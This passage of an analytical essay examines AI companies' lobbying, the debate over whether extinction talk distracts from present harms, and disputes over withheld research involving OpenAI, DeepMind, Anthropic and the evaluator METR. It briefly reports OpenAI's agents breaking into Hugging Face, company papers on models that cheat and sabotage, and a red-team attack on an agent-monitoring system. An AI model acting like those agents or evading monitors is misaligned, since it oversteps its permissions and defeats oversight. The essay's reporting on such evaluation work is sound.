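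Companies' lobbying against regulation also fits poorly with the simple version of the argument. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on catastrophic harm that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. If OpenAI had wanted fear of catastrophe to produce burdensome rules, it should have welcomed this bill. Anthropic first criticised the bill, then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs after legislators amended it. The governor vetoed it. The following year Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish their plans and report serious incidents. Birhane and colleagues found that the most common narrative was that regulation stifles innovation, which is also an argument for fewer rules.

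The evidence better fits a more modest suspicion, that companies may sincerely want some regulation of extreme risks but prefer rules that require little more than they already do. OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety policies before California required them. Such a preference would explain why a company might call for regulation in general and then fight a particular bill. It is also ordinary business behaviour and doesn't require anyone to exaggerate a danger. The best test of the companies' appeals in 2026 will be whether they support a specific bill that gives someone else the power to stop a release.

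### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics also think that warnings about extinction help companies by taking attention away from problems the companies are already causing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told ABC News that people were again discussing existential risk while giving less priority to dangers that exist today. Her main example was military AI, which is already used to kill people, but she also mentioned mass surveillance and the environmental effects of data centres.

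Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in 2025, in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. In three survey experiments, they showed 10,800 people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

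This is good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of danger, but weaker evidence about governments and research funders, which have limited time and money. A minister who worries equally about biological weapons and biased hiring may still have only enough staff to write one set of rules. An experiment with headlines also can't measure the effect of years of speeches, conferences and lobbying.

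Companies talk about present harms as well as extreme risks. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI supports enforceable rules to protect teenagers, including ways to check users' ages. Several states are suing the company over harm to teenagers. OpenAI might prefer rules on age checks to stricter limits on how its chatbot behaves, but it has not tried to keep the subject out of politics.

The strongest case that extinction risk distracts from other harms comes from the lists themselves. The EU's drafters first listed discrimination alongside weapons and loss of control, but in the end gave the strictest treatment only to extreme risks and manipulation. Researchers who test models for hacking can therefore tell companies that the Code always requires their work, while researchers who test for bias can't. The drafters argued that other laws covered discrimination; they had not forgotten it or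 decided it was unimportant. If CDT is right about the gaps in those laws, the drafters' mistake was to rely on protection that did not exist, and they could have made it even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

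## Research that companies held back or restricted

Counts of a company's published papers leave out those it blocked, and outsiders learn about blocked papers only from documents or witnesses. Four disputes in 2025 and 2026 produced some documents and witnesses. OpenAI and Google DeepMind allegedly withheld unwelcome findings, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and Anthropic removed evidence from an outside assessment of its own research.

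### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses, and preferred to release favourable findings. The article relied mostly on anonymous sources. At least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left within a few months. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had told colleagues in a farewell message that the team faced a growing conflict between rigorous analysis and advocating for OpenAI.

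OpenAI replied that the team does rigorous work, including on where AI may cause disruption, and that it had widened the team's scope since hiring its first chief economist. After Cunningham left, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told staff that OpenAI should still talk about hard subjects. But he argued that because the company puts AI into the world, people also expect it to take responsibility for the results and build solutions.

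The two internal messages are better evidence than the anonymous complaints. They show that people at OpenAI disagreed about the team's purpose, but not that OpenAI blocked any particular study. Nobody has publicly identified a finished paper that the company refused to release.

A strict version of Kwon's principle would discourage a lot of systemic research, even though the principle sounds reasonable. An economist, for example, can show that AI is putting people out of work without knowing how to prevent it. OpenAI had used a similar argument eight months earlier, when it dropped persuasion from its main safety policy partly on the grounds that the solutions lay with society.

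OpenAI did publish some research on AI and work. In 2023, *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper by OpenAI researchers and others, estimated that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. In September 2025, the month Cunningham left, the company published GDPval, which compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Judges rated the work of the best model, which Anthropic made, at least as good as the professionals' in nearly half of the comparisons. But a test of how well AI does people's jobs also promotes AI. The complaints were about research that would be much less welcome, like a study of people who had lost those jobs.

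### Stricter review at Google DeepMind

In April 2025, seven current and former researchers told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Papers needed approval from more people, and "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. One said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. Google researchers described the transformer, a design for language models, in 2017, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT on it.

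This is mostly ordinary trade secrecy. Google had published an idea that helped create its main competitor in AI, so it would have had reason to delay such papers even if they had all been favorable to its products.

One current employee alleged that DeepMind had blocked a paper showing Google's Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than rivals, especially OpenAI's GPT-4. The same employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A wish to look better than OpenAI would explain only the first decision. If both accounts are true, managers may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel over whose model was safer, a reason unrelated to the quality of the research.

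Google pointed to the hundreds of papers it publishes each year. A person close to DeepMind said the lab does not block papers on security flaws, but gives the affected company time to fix them first. That explanation addresses the claim about ChatGPT more directly than the one about Gemini. Seven people described the tighter review, so it is well supported, but the claims about both technical papers depend on one unnamed employee.

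### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni were known for a 2025 paper, written with researchers from several companies, on catching misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

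The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Balesni had been working with other companies on promises to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and they wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) also mentioned reports that some material may have gone to an outside safety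 organisation.

Everyone agrees that OpenAI dismissed the three and that it cited their handling of information. OpenAI has not said what they shared, with whom, or which rule they broke. Both sides could be partly right. A researcher might tell an evaluator more than the rules allow because safety seems to require it, and a company might enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient.

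METR's report was already public before the dismissals, and nobody has described a paper that the dismissals prevented. OpenAI also continued to work with evaluators. According to METR's *Updates*, on 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

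The researchers' stronger complaint is that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals may have discouraged remaining staff from disagreeing openly about safety. An employee who has seen a colleague dismissed over contact with METR, and doesn't know what the colleague did wrong, has good reason to say less. If employees do say less, it will affect technical work first, because Balesni's work and METR's investigation were both about monitoring AI systems.

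### What METR depends on

Outside evaluators need a company's permission to study its unreleased models, see how staff use them and interview the people who train them. METR has had more of this access than most evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and a place to work (reported by Akinai Kanehiro in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026).

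METR refuses money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. It relies on donations, and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Some of its support comes from Schmidt Sciences and from recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both backed by early investors in Anthropic. METR also accepts a large amount of free model access from the companies it assesses, which it uses for general research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR discloses this benefit, but a company could withdraw it.

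The rules on publication have changed over time.

| Arrangement | What the company could do | What METR could do |
|---|---|---|
| Some earlier evaluations | Review the report and decide whether to approve it | Publish only with approval |
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | Withdraw silently before approving any disclosures; remove its own non-public information | Publish without approval of the report; mention removals it judged highly relevant |
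| Assessment of Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Redact non-public information | Disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether the findings depended on it |

These terms have improved, but the right to withdraw silently was a serious weakness of the pilot. If a company had left because METR was finding something alarming, readers would not have known that the company had taken part.

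METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how METR's need for good relations with the companies made it slower to object to redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A careful scientist might cut a weak claim anyway, but the report is still better evidence of company influence over an evaluator than anything in METR's accounts, because METR itself describes changing its behaviour. METR stands by its conclusions.

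METR would keep some information confidential even without any pressure, because companies would be unlikely to let outsiders test unreleased models otherwise. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing.

Access also influences which questions METR can ask. Its published assessments of companies cover what AI systems can do, whether they might act against their developers' wishes, and how well companies guard against this. Economists and psychologists would need different records to study job loss or lonely users, and the terms METR has negotiated don't give them access to those records.

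### What Anthropic redacted

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR had spent about eleven weeks analysing the company's internal data and had interviewed employees, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

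METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details might help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Unlike the allegations about OpenAI and DeepMind, the redaction is beyond dispute, and only its purpose is uncertain.

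Anthropic's explanation is believable. It had shown METR data on training methods, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, which competitors would want. Its chief executive had also urged the whole industry in September to slow down, and publishing a guide to faster research would have helped it speed up. But hiding the data also protects Anthropic's lead, so the company had a commercial reason to redact it, apart from any concern about safety.

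Redactions can remove information that isn't bad news. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it also put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

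The public sentence was accurate but sounded more reassuring than the private one. The difference mattered because readers might start to worry at a factor of two. Yet METR was able to publish the comparison while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which is some evidence that Anthropic was not trying to suppress embarrassing findings.

The redactions harm outside scientists more than they weaken METR's main conclusion. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. A few weeks earlier, METR's Ajeya Cotra had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that readers should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence lets other companies copy good safety practices and outsiders notice when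 an evaluator is too friendly to the company it evaluates. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

METR's researchers apparently changed their minds, which is one reason to trust METR here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that they had not expected much acceleration, and that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from accelerating further, but accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report. Mowshowitz also wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

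The withheld evidence was technical, but it bears on the systemic question of how a government could limit the speed of AI development. To do that, the government would need to know how fast the companies are going and what might slow them down.

### Telling suppression from secrecy

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep research private. Publishing it could give competitors a valuable method, help hackers exploit an unfixed flaw, or help someone make a biological weapon. Suppression means withholding a finding because it is unwelcome. Legitimate secrecy and suppression can look identical to outsiders, but they should leave different records.

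| Question | Ordinary secrecy | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| What does the company withhold? | Details that a competitor or attacker could use, whether or not the findings flatter it | Unflattering findings that nobody could exploit |
| How long for? | Until it has fixed the flaw or lost the commercial advantage | Indefinitely, with no stated condition for release |
| What do reviewers ask authors to change? | Specific methods, numbers or instructions | The conclusion, tone or choice of subject |
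| Whom does it punish? | Anyone who breaks the rule | Mainly critics |

By these tests, the six-month delay at DeepMind looks like secrecy, and so do most of Anthropic's redactions. The alleged decision on the Gemini paper looks more like suppression. How to classify the dismissals at OpenAI depends on the last row, about which we know almost nothing.

The economists' case is different because companies have less reason to keep economic research secret. A competitor would gain little from learning that chatbots have reduced wages, and a hacker would gain nothing. A company might have to protect its customers' data, but it could do that by publishing only totals. If it turned out that OpenAI had withheld a finished study on job losses, that would therefore reveal more about its motives than withholding most technical papers would.

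Only one of the four cases clearly concerned systemic research, but companies also have less of it to block, because they employ far fewer people to study wages than to study models. To tell whether they are more tolerant of systemic research, we would need to know what proportion of each type, systemic research and research on models, they block.

In December 2020, Reuters reported from internal documents and interviews that Google had introduced an extra review for research on "sensitive topics". A senior manager had told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems to strike a positive tone. A draft had warned that such systems could spread disinformation and polarise politics, while the published paper said they could promote accurate information and fairness. This is evidence that Google intervened in research on a partly systemic subject, and it is more convincing than the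 evidence in any of the four later cases because reporters could compare the instruction with the change in the text.

Courts have a procedure for recording what is withheld and why. The *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from a copyright case, explains that anyone who wants to hide part of a filing must list each passage and state the legitimate interest at stake, the injury that disclosure would cause, and why a smaller redaction would not be enough. The judge receives both the full and redacted texts.

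METR's table lists the redactions, but Anthropic has publicly given only one general reason for them, and no independent reviewer has checked that reason against the hidden passages. For research inside companies, the equivalent would be a log of every paper sent for review, with its subject, its main finding, the decision and the reason. An auditor could then check whether reviewers reject papers with findings unfavorable to the company more often than papers with favorable findings that reveal just as much to competitors.

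### Embarrassing results and rebellious staff

Companies do release research that makes them look bad, including their own papers on models that cheat and sabotage, and they have let METR criticise them in public. METR (2026) found in May that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from outside the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the company's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

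A company set on hiding every unwelcome result would not have invited these reviews. But the companies have been open mainly about whether models are dangerous, which is little evidence of how they would treat a study that blamed them for unemployment.

Employees are another check on managers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how leading researchers challenged their employers in autumn 2026. Such researchers are very hard to replace, and companies have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. At OpenAI, president Greg Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff say they also helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting bills in Illinois and California. OpenAI says it bases its policies on what it sees in its own technology, and sources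 told Curi that executives were also responding to public anger and safety incidents.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition on slowing the pace of development. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton, who was moving to METR, blamed competition for making every frontier company spend too little on safety. This problem differs from agenda capture because a company in a race may neglect every kind of safety research without objecting to any particular finding.

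Staff pressure makes it harder for companies to withhold research that the staff care about. But the employees with the most leverage are machine learning researchers, and their best-known protests have been about safety practices, the speed of development and political spending. When the economists complained that OpenAI was discouraging research on job losses, no comparable protest followed. Cunningham now works at METR.
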